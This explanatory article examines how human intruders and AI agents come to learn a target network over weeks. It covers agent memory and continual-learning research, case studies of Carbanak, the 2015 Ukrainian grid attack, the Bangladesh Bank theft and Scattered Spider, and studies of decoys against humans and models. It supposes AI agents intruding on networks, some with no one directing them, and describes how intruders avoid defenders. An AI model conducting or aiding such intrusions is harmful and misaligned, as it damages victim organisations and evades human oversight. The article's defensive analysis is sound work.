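# How human intruders and AI agents learn a target network over weeks

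## What there is to learn about a network, and where an AI agent can keep it

A network intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's computers. Operators, the people who carry out or direct intrusions, arrive knowing how corporate networks usually work, how software fails and how people are deceived. They lack target knowledge, meaning the facts particular to the victim. An operator who has broken into twenty companies still does not know which of the next company's four thousand machines holds the payroll, who looks after it, or whether anyone would notice an intruder there. Finding out can take weeks or months.

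An AI system would start with the same gap, because its training gives it general skills but, leaks aside, almost no knowledge of the inside of a particular hospital's or bank's network. Scenarios in which an AI system holds a network for weeks, whether a criminal directs it or nobody does, assume that it can learn the network. Its ability to do so depends on what there is to learn and where it can keep what it learns.

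An intrusion usually begins with a stolen password, a deceived employee, or a machine that faces the internet and lacks a security update. At first the intruder sees roughly what one member of staff would see. The intruder then works out which machines exist, what they do and which accounts may use them, and spreads to other machines and to accounts with wider rights. Each new machine reveals others, so the intruder alternates between exploring and spreading until reaching the goal, which may be copying documents, diverting a payment, locking files for ransom, or staying in the network to keep reading what is there. General skill can be enough to get in, but knowledge of the target matters more with every step after that.

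### Four kinds of target knowledge

A newcomer to a target network has four main things to learn: its naming conventions, its administrators' habits, what its monitoring covers, and the organisation's business processes. The organisation writes some of this down, a patient reader can infer some from many small traces, and some becomes visible only over time.

Naming conventions are the rules by which an organisation labels its machines, accounts and shared folders. A hospital group might use site, department, function and number, so that LDS-RAD-PRT-02 is the second printer in radiology at Leeds, and might add a final T when the machine is a training copy with invented patient records. IT handbooks often set out the rule, but a newcomer without one can infer most of it from a few dozen names and then use a list of thousands of machines as a rough map of the organisation. Exceptions take longer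 to learn, such as a server that kept its old name after its function changed.

Handbooks are a poor guide to how administrators work. Policy may allow software updates on any evening, but the one administrator who looks after the file servers installs them on Thursdays and writes up the change the next morning in her own abbreviations. Nobody writes these habits down, but a reader who collects forty timestamps, support tickets and messages can see a pattern that no single one shows.

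Of the four kinds of knowledge, what monitoring covers is probably the easiest to be confidently wrong about. Some of it is written down. A university's diagrams may show that its security staff collect logs from the central servers but not from the laboratory computers that research groups bought. But diagrams go out of date, and they don't show whether anyone reads the alerts or which ones that person ignores. An insider can ask, but an intruder mostly has to interpret silence, which could equally mean that nobody is watching or that somebody has noticed and is waiting.

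Business processes are the routines for getting work done, such as who approves what, in which order, and at what point in the month. A finance manual takes a minute to read, but it may require two signatures above a certain sum and leave out that the deputy signs for the director every August. An observer who watches for one week sees a month-end closing only if it falls in that week, and needs to see at least two closings to tell what is routine from what is a one-off. Old mail and past calendars, where they exist, shorten the wait because they record earlier cycles.

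New employees learn the same things as intruders in their first months, and the argument over whether AI systems can do so has mostly been about ordinary office work. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, that coding is a special case because the code is a written record of the work, which few other jobs have. His own video editors, by contrast, spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. Amodei instead used coding to argue that reading the code into its context gives a model at once what a human engineer might need six months to absorb. A network may be only partly documented. A model can read machine names, configuration files and support tickets in bulk, but who stands in for whom in August may not be written down anywhere.

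### The agent and its three stores

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, and its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training. An agent is a language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model chooses again. This software, called the harness, runs the tools and controls what text the model receives at each turn. An agent can keep knowledge in its context window, in external memory, or in its weights.

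The context window is the limited amount of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. If it holds two hundred machine names from the hospital, a capable model can usually interpret the next one correctly, although its weights have not changed. This is called in-context learning. How much experience fits in the window depends heavily on the format. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and that ten billion hold eight months. If text and audio are enough to represent the work, about forty million tokens might hold several months of it. Amodei, referring to words a person reads, told Patel that a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. Much of what an intruder would study is text, so the higher estimates of how much fits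 are more relevant.

The window still fills up. The harness can then use compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter summary. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes this step as irreversible and often lossy. When the session ends, the window's contents are lost. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay, compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones.

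External memory consists of notes, files, databases or graphs stored outside the model. For example, the agent might write down that machine names give the site, department, function and number, in that order, and read that note at the start of the next day's session. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes an arrangement that AI products already use in some form, in which short notes always stay in context and the model opens longer documentation on disk when it needs it. Selecting the entries for the current step is called retrieval. The store can grow far beyond the context window, and a person can inspect or correct single entries. But the notes affect the model only through the context window, so an entry that is never retrieved has no effect. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this functional forgetting.

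Keeping the naming rule in the weights would require weight updating, which means training the deployed model further on the hospital's own names and logs until it interprets them correctly without a note in its context. The model then doesn't need to look anything up. However, training is expensive, a single fact is hard to find and remove afterwards, and new training can damage older abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

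An agent can use these stores together. *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a core model with a working memory for the current step and a separate long-term memory. The agent retrieves entries from long-term memory as needed, and occasional training moves the most useful lessons into the core model. Some taxonomies also list the internal activations that a model computes as it reads. These are a processed form of context, and for most purposes can be counted as context.

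### What counts as continual learning

People who agree on all the facts can disagree about whether an AI intruder would need continual learning, because they define the term differently.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks that build on one another, puts both uses into one piece of notation. At stage n a learner has weights θₙ and a persistent state sₙ outside the weights, such as notes and saved skills. Experience eₙ arrives, and an update rule U produces new values for both:

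(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The classical definition of continual learning, from research on neural networks, requires θ to change, while the definition for language-model agents accepts a change in θ, in s, or in both. With frozen weights, the right-hand side becomes (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). Only the notes then change from one stage to the next, which still counts as continual learning under the second definition. All 17 systems in the benchmark's evaluation ran with frozen weights.

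The broad usage of "continual learning" has spread. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, traces the move from updating parameters alone to accumulating abilities in several places outside the model. *Panini* (2026) counts even in-context learning as "non-parametric continual learning", but adds that in-context learning by itself does not determine what to select, store or accumulate. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), Andrew Lampinen defines the term by its result, as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. A chat model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones lacks that ability, and notes supply part of it.

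*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) also judges continual learning by results and requires competence to grow as the world changes. This matters on a network because administrators replace servers and staff leave. Change that makes earlier knowledge false in this way is called concept drift. The paper distinguishes slow trends, sudden changes in single facts, and changes caused by the agent's own earlier actions. An intruder would face the third kind whenever defenders react.

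*Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, takes a narrow view of learning, equating it with updating weights. Steven Byrnes (2026) argues for this view most fully in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. His standard examples of "real" continual learning are a game-playing program after a million games against itself and a person after twenty years in a new career. He says both have acquired knowledge, meaning new ways of conceiving the world, while a scratchpad or database only keeps track of information. A reader asked him about an agent that records its user's favourite colour in a database and looks it up later. Byrnes replied that this is definitely not "real" continual learning, but that he had no opinion on whether to call it "continual learning" without the qualifier.

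The definition is based on a thought experiment in which a model is trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given a linear algebra textbook in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on the subject, because each sentence of the book explains one unfamiliar concept through another, and the model has to make sense of all of it afresh for every token it produces, however many notes it has added. One commenter objected that the notes could be good explanations that make later steps easier, and that training could reward a model for writing them. Byrnes concedes that nobody has run the experiment.

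Even if Byrnes is right, his argument applies less to target knowledge than to new science. A naming convention or a payment rule is a new fact built from concepts a model already has, such as printers, departments and invoices, so by his own distinction most target knowledge is information. He does think models are more likely to fail on private code bases full of interlocking peculiarities, and an old corporate network that has been through two mergers may well resemble one. *When Memories Get Good* argues, more optimistically, that context and notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, though it acknowledges that current models are not very good at writing or using such notes.

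Under the broad definition, the answer is yes for any agent whose work runs longer than one context window, and a file of notes already supplies a simple form of what it needs. Under the narrow definition, the answer depends on whether context and notes can hold enough knowledge of the target for weeks of work, or whether the model's weights have to change.

### Storing, recalling and using

A file of notes doesn't prove that an agent will use what it has learned. In the example of the hospital's training copies, suppose the agent learns on day two that a final T in a machine's name means its patients are invented, but on day nine spends hours on such a machine as though the records were real. The agent may never have stored the fact, it may have stored it but not recalled it when it mattered, or the note may have been in its context all along without affecting what it did.

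*MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for memory systems, includes a harmless example of failed recall. The system was told that Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The test question was whether she would write from a distant resort. Retrieval returned only that she writes "during certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe" instead of "no". *Know It, Act on It* (2026) illustrates failed use with an assistant that remembers a user's pollen allergy but ignores it when planning a spring outing.

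Failure to use retrieved facts is not rare. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), retrieval gave the agent the correct, latest value in 55 test episodes, and the agent ignored it in 25 of them (45%). Better retrieval barely changed that rate. Even agents with a clean full transcript in view ignored up to half of the facts when an episode involved several. The sample is small, but *Mem2ActBench* (2026) is consistent with this finding. As memory systems get stronger, evidence that the agent retrieved but did not use accounts for a rising share of errors, although failed retrieval remains the largest category even for strong systems.

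Tests of recall alone therefore overstate what an agent gets out of its memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposes four checks instead: preservation, access, utilization and effect. Preservation, access and utilization correspond to storing, recalling and using, while effect concerns whether the outcome improved. To isolate the contribution of memory, the same system runs once with its accumulated experience and once after a reset:

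gain = performance with accumulated experience − performance after a reset

Gain can be negative, and in the tests of *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), accumulated material frequently made systems worse through stale beliefs and false generalisations. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) similarly compares answers to each question with and without memory, and classifies the memory's effect as beneficial, harmful, ignored or neutral. The "ignored" label needs some care, since an answer can stay the same because the model would have been right without the memory.

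One can also test whether an agent uses a note by deleting it and watching what changes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent, Eko, that learns by writing notes to itself and loses a skill when the written technique for it is deleted. This is good evidence that Eko uses its notes. An investigator who finds an agent's notes on a seized server knows only that they were stored. To show that the notes changed the intrusion, the investigator would have to compare the agent's behaviour with and without them, or find an action in the logs that makes little sense unless the agent had the note in its context.

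## What human intruders learned about their victims

In January 2016, Rob Joyce headed Tailored Access Operations, the unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that breaks into foreign networks. In a San Francisco conference talk that month, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (2016), he told security professionals how to keep out intruders like his own staff. According to The Register's *NSA's top hacking boss explains how to protect your network*, he claimed that in many cases the NSA knows a network better than the people who designed and run it. Wired's *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How To Keep Him Out Of Your System* quotes him on part of the reason, which is that defenders know which technologies they intended to use, whereas his teams know "the technologies that are actually in use in that network".

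The distinction makes the claim narrower and easier to believe. A university's network diagram shows what its IT department planned. It leaves out the server that a research group put under a desk, and perhaps the heating controls, which Joyce mentioned as a useful way in. An intruder who checks what is actually connected finds both. The IT staff still know far more about why the network is set up as it is and who to call when it fails, but they can be wrong about the few machines that matter to the intruder.

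Before breaking in, Joyce's teams worked out who the key staff were, which email accounts mattered and how far the network extended. What they learned could stay true for years. In some cases NSA staff tested a network's defences, reported the weaknesses and found them still there two years later, so they began each return visit by checking the old list. Joyce also said that defenders often missed suspicious activity that their own logs had recorded. He feared a device that copies all the network's traffic, with somebody paying attention to what it collects. Endace (2017), which wrote approvingly about such recording, quoted this remark.

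All this comes from a man with an interest in his unit's reputation. The press accounts of the talk give no figures and name no foreign target. eWeek reported that the security expert Bruce Schneier was sceptical of the NSA's motives for giving the talk, although he thought the advice was good. Cases in which outsiders examined what intruders left behind are better evidence.

### Recording bank staff at work

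The most detailed of these cases began when cash machines in Ukraine paid out money to people who, according to security camera footage, had not touched them. One of the banks asked the security company Kaspersky to investigate. Its analysts found nothing malicious on the cash machines but found malicious software on a computer connected to them. Kaspersky's *Carbanak APT* (2015) describes a criminal group that used this software to rob banks directly instead of stealing from individual customers.

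The group understood banking software in general, but Kaspersky explained in a companion post that the group did not necessarily know in advance how a particular bank worked, because procedures differ between banks. After a deceptive email had given the group a first computer, its members explored the network by hand, looking for the machines of administrators and other useful staff. In some banks they may have infected hundreds of computers. To learn a bank's procedures, they used software that logged what employees typed and recorded video of their screens, focusing particularly on system administrators.

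The video quality was poor, which kept the files small, but the picture was clear enough to show what the user was doing. The software recorded only while the user was active and named each file after the program in use, so the group could find the interesting recordings and discard the rest. The group's servers also held internal emails, manuals, passwords and cryptographic keys from the banks. Much of this was text, which a language model could process with far less computation than the recordings.

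A robbery took two to four months on average, from the first infected computer to the theft. This fits Kaspersky's dates for the whole campaign. It detected the first infections in December 2013 and believes the first successful thefts took place between February and April 2014. The intruders used those months both to reach the right computers and to learn how to use them. Kaspersky doesn't divide the time between the two, so two to four months is an upper limit on how long the learning took.

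The thefts imitated normal work. In some banks the group entered false transactions into the internal database after the verification stage. In others it used the bank's own tools to add payments to the queue, or raised an account's balance and moved the surplus. It sent money abroad through SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. It also made cash machines pay out to waiting accomplices at set times, using the standard programs that staff use to test and control the machines. Kaspersky knew of no case where the group had exploited a flaw in any of these services. The group worked out which employee had permission to do what it wanted, and then acted as that employee.

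The order of steps mattered to intruders because a payment entered after verification might not be checked. A manual might describe the check, but a recording of a clerk processing a morning's transactions shows when it actually happens and what the clerk does when something looks odd.

Investigators had the recordings, so they could document what the group collected. They had to infer what it understood, but the inference is strong because the thefts matched the recorded procedures. Kaspersky also noticed that the group rarely seemed to take more than about $10 million from a bank. The reason is less certain. Kaspersky suggested that either the accomplices who moved the money could not handle more, or banks budget for fraud losses up to about that amount and investigate smaller losses less thoroughly. If the second explanation is right, the group had learned something subtle about its victims'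 business, but no evidence favours it over the first.

The well-known total of up to $1 billion in losses is also uncertain. Kaspersky counted up to 100 targets and estimated losses of $2.5 million to about $10 million per bank, so the total would reach $1 billion only if nearly every target had lost the maximum. The company could say only that at least half of the affected banks had lost money.

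### Three power companies and a central bank

In two other well-known cases nobody published recordings or notes, and investigators worked backwards from what the intruders managed to do.

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. They attacked all three within 30 minutes, remotely using the companies' own control systems to open breakers at substations. Dispatchers who had lost control of their keyboards and mice could see the breakers opening on their screens. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* concludes that the intruders probably did extensive reconnaissance of the networks first. In a 2021 update to the report, the US government attributed the attack to the Russian state.

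The intruders needed to know a lot about their targets. They had to find a route from the office network to the separate network that controls substations. Each of the three companies ran a different control system, and the intruders used all three. They damaged the devices that carry commands to the substations so that staff could not close the breakers again remotely. At one company, they had scheduled the main data centre's backup power supply to shut down a few hours into the attack. Somebody also flooded a call centre with thousands of calls, which kept customers from reporting outages.

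SANS, a US training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's body for sharing security information, analysed the attack together in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). They rated the intruders' capacity for long reconnaissance above their tools and technical expertise, basing this judgement on the attack's outcome. They could not tell from the information they had whether the intruders had copied any documents out of the networks, but they thought that nobody could have run such an attack without exploring first.

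That inference is sound, since succeeding with three unfamiliar control systems in half an hour would take remarkable luck, but the intruders may have learned some of what they knew outside the victims' networks. Ordinary searches could reveal who supplied the three control systems, and equipment makers had published detailed lists of installed devices online. SANS and E-ISAC also think the intruders probably owned similar devices and tested their sabotage on them beforehand. A team that knows which product a company uses can practise on its own copy for as long as it likes, and then needs the company's network only for local details.

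There is good evidence that the intruders were inside for weeks before the blackout, and they were likely there for six months. SANS and E-ISAC put their access at more than six months, and Anna Dudka, a spokeswoman quoted by NDTV, said at least six. Both estimates fit a series of deceptive emails that began in March 2015, although ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial systems, considered a link between the emails and the blackout probable but unconfirmed. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) gives a shorter but firmer figure from one of the companies, where the intruders' first action was to create accounts for themselves. Monitoring new accounts there would have given a warning weeks before the attack. However, ICS-CERT depended largely on interviews and could not examine the technical evidence independently.

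In February 2016, six weeks after the blackout, intruders used the connection to SWIFT at Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, to tell the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out the bank's money. They tried to steal $951 million, and $81 million was still missing when BAE Systems' *Two bytes to $951m* (2016) appeared that April. The British company had found what it believed were the thieves' tools in online collections of malicious software.

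The main tool hid the theft. SecurityWeek reported that it could delete or alter the records of particular transfers, and that it spoiled the confirmations the bank's system would otherwise have printed for staff. It was set to stop monitoring messages at 6 a.m. on 6 February, and SecurityWeek noted that the fraudulent transfers took place in the two days before that. The tool's makers evidently knew how the bank had installed its SWIFT software and that printed confirmations could expose the theft. BAE Systems concluded that they had written the tool for one victim's infrastructure.

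A finished tool is much stronger evidence of what its makers knew than of how they found out or how long they took. Some of the knowledge behind this one may have been about SWIFT's software, which many banks use, rather than about Bangladesh Bank. The timing fits a plan to act while the office was quiet, since 6 February 2016 was a Saturday and the weekend in Bangladesh is Friday and Saturday, but anybody could have got that from a calendar. Bangladeshi police told reporters at the time that they had not found the tool at the bank, although their examination was still going on (Fortune, 2016).

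In the US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018), prosecutors later charged Park Jin Hyok, whom they describe as a member of a hacking team sponsored by the North Korean government. Bangla Tribune's *North Korean hacker behind Bangladesh Bank heist* quotes their allegation that the team got in through deceptive emails, reached the terminals connected to SWIFT, and broke into several other banks by similar methods between 2015 and 2018. If that is right, part of what the team learned at one bank was useful at the next, which makes it closer to general skill than to knowledge of a particular target.

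### Listening to the defenders

Scattered Spider, a criminal group that targets large companies and their IT help desks, often searches a victim's email, Slack and Microsoft Teams messages to learn whether the defenders have noticed the intrusion. Its members also frequently join the calls on which the victim's staff plan their response.

This account comes from FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), a warning written with counterparts in Canada, Australia and Britain. It was updated in July 2025, drawing on investigations that ran to June of that year. The passage on response calls is not marked as new in the update. The agencies report as fact that the group eavesdrops on these calls, but say only that it likely does so to find out how defenders are hunting it and prepare other ways in.

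An intruder's knowledge of the defenders' plans goes out of date much faster than knowledge of a bank's payment routine, because the defenders may change their plans several times a day. An agent working from stored notes would have to recheck any entry about those plans before relying on it.

The 2025 additions describe how members of the group learn a company's password reset procedure by telephone before they get in. They call the company several times, first to find out what its help desk asks for when an employee needs a new password. They then collect those details about one employee and call the help desk posing as that person. They don't need a manual or stolen document, because the help desk staff explain the procedure a piece at a time, in conversations that each seem harmless.

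### What the intruders learned, by kind

The table shows the evidence for each of the four kinds of target knowledge in these cases. "Documented" means that investigators reported that the intruders collected the relevant material or asked the relevant questions. "Inferred" means that investigators, or a reader of their reports, can deduce that the intruders had the knowledge from how they used it.

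| Case | Naming conventions | Administrators' habits | Monitoring coverage | Business processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbanak banks, from 2013 | No clear evidence | Documented: screen recordings of administrators | Inferred: thefts bypassed controls that focused on customer accounts | Documented: recordings, emails and manuals |
| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | No clear evidence | Inferred: use of the staff's own remote-access routes | No clear evidence | Inferred: use of three control systems and disruption of repairs |
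| Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | No clear evidence | No clear evidence | Inferred: suppression of printed confirmations | Inferred: same tool, and timing of the transfers |
| Scattered Spider's victims, to 2025 | No clear evidence | Documented in part: searches for login instructions and backups | Documented: reading messages and joining response calls | Documented: calls about password resets |

The empty column for naming conventions is surprising, because names are among the first things an intruder sees. Investigators may not think naming conventions are worth reporting, or the intruders may rarely have needed to work them out because they could look directly at what a machine did or who was using it. The cases don't show which explanation is right, but they don't support the idea that decoding names is a major part of the work.

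There is also little evidence that intruders learned how well their victims monitored their networks, except in the case of Scattered Spider. ICS-CERT found that only one of the six Ukrainian organisations it visited was monitoring its control network as the agency recommends, and that this one was not among the three that lost power. The intruders may have discovered that the other networks were poorly monitored, or they may have been careless and lucky, and outside observers can't tell which.

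Intruders can expose themselves by gathering information, because they usually have to move recordings or documents out of the network, and larger transfers are easier to notice. At one Russian bank, investigators found the Carbanak software after a system raised an alarm because a central server was sending data to China.

### Which goals needed familiarity

These cases don't prove that the intruders needed to know as much as they did. Nobody has measured how much familiarity with the network helps in a human intrusion, because that would require a second team with the same passwords but no familiarity to attempt the same theft. The cases do allow a rougher test, which is to ask how far a competent stranger with the same access would have got toward each goal.

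At the Carbanak banks, an intruder who had not studied their systems could probably have emptied some cash machines. That took standard maintenance programs and a computer connected to the machines, so the main thing to learn was which computer to use. Inserting a false payment after the verification step required more local knowledge. An intruder who did not know where that step was would have had to guess, and a wrong guess would have put the payment in front of the person whose job was to catch it.

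Some parts of the Ukrainian attack were also easier than others. The intruders finished by running a program that erases computers, which takes little more than access. But SANS and E-ISAC stress that none of the malicious software could have caused the blackout without people working the control systems directly. An engineer who knew the industry might have managed that at one company after a short look at a dispatcher's screen, but months of preparation would have made a difference in doing it at three companies in half an hour while obstructing the repairs. The companies still restored power within hours because their staff knew how to switch the equipment by hand, where the intruders could not interfere.

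In the Bangladesh theft, the payment orders followed a format common to all SWIFT members, so someone who knew little about the bank might have sent them from the right terminal. Reaching that terminal may not have been hard, since police said the bank had no firewall. The thieves used their knowledge of the bank to conceal the theft. This delayed its discovery, which matters a great deal when money has to pass through several accounts before it is out of reach.

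Intruders need to know the least about a victim when they steal data in bulk. According to the FBI and CISA, members of Scattered Spider found a victim's account with Snowflake, a company that stores data for other businesses, and immediately ran thousands of queries to copy as much as they could. They did not have to understand the victim's business, because the victim knows what the data are worth and will work out the damage when the extortion demand arrives. The same group still studied the help desk to get in, so a hurried theft can follow careful preparation.

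Familiarity with the victim seems to have mattered most when the intruder's actions had to pass for normal work, or when the intruder had to run specialised equipment as its owner would. It mattered little when the damage was complete before anyone could react. Forgetting everything each evening would therefore hinder an AI agent much less in copying a database than in posing as a bank clerk for a month, though the agent might still need help to find the database.

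In February 2024 US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a group they attribute to the Chinese state, had kept its access to some American infrastructure organisations for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis. Intruders who keep access for later use have to update their knowledge of the network as machines and staff change. Because the agencies described preparation rather than an attack, their account can't show how much of that knowledge an attack would require.

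Published cases are also a poor sample of intrusions in general. Security companies and newspapers write about the unusual ones, and a group that films bank clerks for three months makes a better story than a thief who copies a database in an afternoon. Adrian Nish of BAE Systems told reporters that he could not think of another case in which criminals had gone to such lengths as the Bangladesh thieves to customise their software for the victim's environment, which suggests that they were untypical. The most patient intruders may also be missing from the sample because nobody has found them. How often intruders study their victims this closely is therefore unknown, and the stays of two to six months in these reports may not be typical.

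## What limits how fast a network can be learned

Carbanak robberies took two to four months. How much sooner a faster learner would have been ready depends on what used up that time. Four things can slow a newcomer down. The newcomer may have a lot to read, may have to infer facts from scattered traces, and may have to wait for events that have not happened yet. What the newcomer has already learned also keeps going out of date.

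A language model reads much faster than a person, so reading time hardly limits how fast it can learn a network. Speed also helps it draw inferences from traces it already has. Speed doesn't shorten the wait for events such as the end of the month, or prevent changes such as an administrator resigning.

### Reading and inferring

A person reading 250 words a minute needs 50 hours to read a million tokens, or about 750,000 words. A model can process them in minutes. A large organisation's handbooks, tickets and configuration files may run to many times that length, and a human operator would never open most of them. An agent could, so it might find things that human intruders miss. But it still has to get the documents without being noticed, which may limit it more than reading speed does.

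How much an intruder can infer about a network depends on how many traces exist. An administrator who installs updates on Thursdays leaves one timestamp a week, so collecting forty timestamps takes forty weeks of logs. A model can compare all forty at once if the logs go back that far, but if the company deletes its logs after a month, only four are available, however fast the model reads. Reading faster also doesn't help when two explanations predict the same traces, for example when nobody seems to have answered an alert.

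### Waiting

In three weeks an observer sees at most one month-end closing. Seeing two takes one to two months, depending on the day of arrival.

Exceptions to a routine are harder, because nobody knows when the next one is due. Suppose an intruder watches a finance department for 20 working days, and on every one of them a second person approves each large payment. Let p be the probability that a given day contains an exception. If p is the same every day and the days are independent, the probability of 20 days without an exception is (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

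(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

After four weeks (20 working days) of perfect regularity, the intruder still can't rule out exceptions on about 14% of days, which would mean nearly three in the next four weeks. Surgeons have the same problem with complications that none of their patients has had yet. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper bound at 3/n after n cases. The rule is given for more than 30 cases, so it is only approximate here, but 3/20 is 15%, close to the exact answer. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 working days, or nearly three months, and getting it below 1% takes 299, or more than a year.

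The real rate may be far lower than the bound. An intruder who knows that finance departments rarely waive a second approval can reasonably be more confident of this, but that confidence is based on other organisations and could be wrong about this one.

Both assumptions can fail, usually to the intruder's disadvantage. Exceptions may cluster, as when a broken system forces staff to skip a step for a week, so 20 days give fewer than 20 independent chances to see one. The rate of exceptions may also vary over the year. An intruder who sees 20 regular days in June learns little about August, when the deputy signs for the director.

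Speed can help in one way, by letting an agent watch ten clerks with the same routine at once, which a human operator would struggle to do. Over 20 days, the agent observes 200 clerk-days, and the rule of three puts the bound at 1.5% per clerk per day. This works only if the clerks' exceptions are independent of one another, and it doesn't help with anything that affects them all on the same day, such as the closing.

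### When documents replace waiting

A runbook gives step-by-step instructions for running a system, but only a record of past events, such as tickets, shows how often people break those instructions. An agent could read two years of tickets, covering about 500 working days, on its first morning. If they contain no exception, the upper bound on the exception rate falls to 0.6% of working days. Calendars also show what is planned, such as staff leave in August or the weekend when the mail system will move.

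This replaces waiting only if staff record exceptions when they happen. They probably record a failed update, because somebody has to repair it. They are less likely to open a ticket for a payment they approved by phone because the director was on a train.

Practice tends to drift from written procedure where the procedure is slow to follow and nobody checks, where it was written mainly to satisfy an auditor, or where the system has since changed. The two stay closer where software enforces the rule. If the payment system won't release money without a second approval, the manual is probably right about that step, although one person may know both passwords. A reader who has both the runbook and the tickets can compare them, which is tedious for a person but easy for a model. Old tickets and mail are therefore more sensitive than they look, since an intruder who can't read them has to wait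 for events to happen to see how the work is done.

### How target knowledge ages

A password change immediately makes one fact in the intruder's notes wrong. The intruder finds out at the next login, and the failed attempt may alert somebody. Staff changes are harder for the intruder to notice. When an administrator who worked on Thursdays leaves, her old tickets still show that habit, but her successor may work on Mondays. A migration, which moves systems to new machines or a new supplier, can make names, backup locations and monitoring diagrams outdated all at once. The old server may stay switched on for months, so an intruder with outdated notes finds a machine that still works but holds data nobody uses any more.

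A plan that depends on several facts is more likely to go out of date than any one of them. Suppose a plan depends on ten facts, each with a 95% chance of still being true after a month. If they change independently, the chance that all ten still hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. After three months it is about 21%. The 95% is invented, and the published intrusion reports don't give real rates. They do suggest that the rates vary widely, from the weaknesses that Joyce's staff found unrepaired after two years to the response plans that Scattered Spider's victims might change within a day.

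An agent could reread the ticket queue every hour and notice a planned migration before it happens. Concept-drift benchmarks test whether an agent that notices such a change also drops its old belief. Each check of the queue gives defenders one more action to notice.

Defenders can deliberately make an intruder's knowledge of the network go out of date faster. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) connected a decoy login service to the access controls of a small test system. A client that logged in to the decoy lost access to the real system within 303 milliseconds, even though its credential was valid, while a legitimate client was unaffected. This was a single laboratory measurement, but a delay that short would leave a human or AI intruder almost no time to use the credential.

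### Decoys and people

A decoy is a fake machine, file or credential that no legitimate user needs. Defenders mainly use decoys as alarms, but decoys also give intruders false information about the network.

*Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, 2022) describes a pilot study in which three red-teamers, professionals who attack networks to test their security, attacked a working research network four times, about six months apart. The first time, they did not know about the decoys and aimed 83% of their attacks at them, although decoys made up 19% of the machines. When these attacks failed, they blamed their typing or their tools. The third time, the researchers told them that the network contained decoys when it had none. The team spent a lot of time looking for decoys, confidently labelled some real machines as fake, and never worked out that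 there were none. The pilot had three participants and no control group, so it could only suggest what to test next.

The Tularosa study tested decoys and warnings of deception on 139 red-teamers, who each spent a day alone on an identical copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For some of them, the researchers added 50 decoys, which answered scans like real machines but which nobody could break into. They also warned some participants, both with and without decoys, that there might be deception on the network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) compared the four resulting groups, 123 participants in all. EternalBlue, in the last column, is an attack on a well-known Windows flaw that the researchers had left open on several machines.

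| Group | Participants | Successful attacks reported, average | Alerts from EternalBlue attempts on real machines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

The paper's pooled averages don't quite fit these group averages, so the order of the groups is more reliable than the exact figures. Where there were decoys, 52% of the commands that included a machine's address were aimed at a decoy, and every participant set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. The only person who correctly identified any decoys had been warned, also mistook several real machines for decoys, and wrote that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot".

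A warning without decoys had no statistically significant effect, although some participants in that group blamed deception for their wasted day. Decoys also doubled the number of machines, so part of their effect may have come from participants having more machines to examine. The participants had one day, but over half of them normally spend a week or more on a job. With three weeks, they might have distinguished the real machines from the decoys.

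A later account of another experiment, Moonraker, supports the same conclusion. Moonraker tested deception on the computers themselves. According to Ferguson-Walter, its participants spent 3.5 times as many minutes trying to connect to decoys as they spent on real machines, and fewer of them finished the task.

### Decoys and AI agents

In a test that used snapshots of systems, language models were easier to fool than people. The security company Horizon3.ai showed 21 models 174 snapshots, such as file listings and server logs, and asked which lines looked worth attacking and which looked like traps. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) summarises the study and reports that the models fell for about 78% of the traps, compared with 37% for human testers. The models also found more of the real weaknesses, about 77% compared with 44%. When a model's own reasoning flagged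 something as suspicious, the model still chose it as a target in about 73% of cases.

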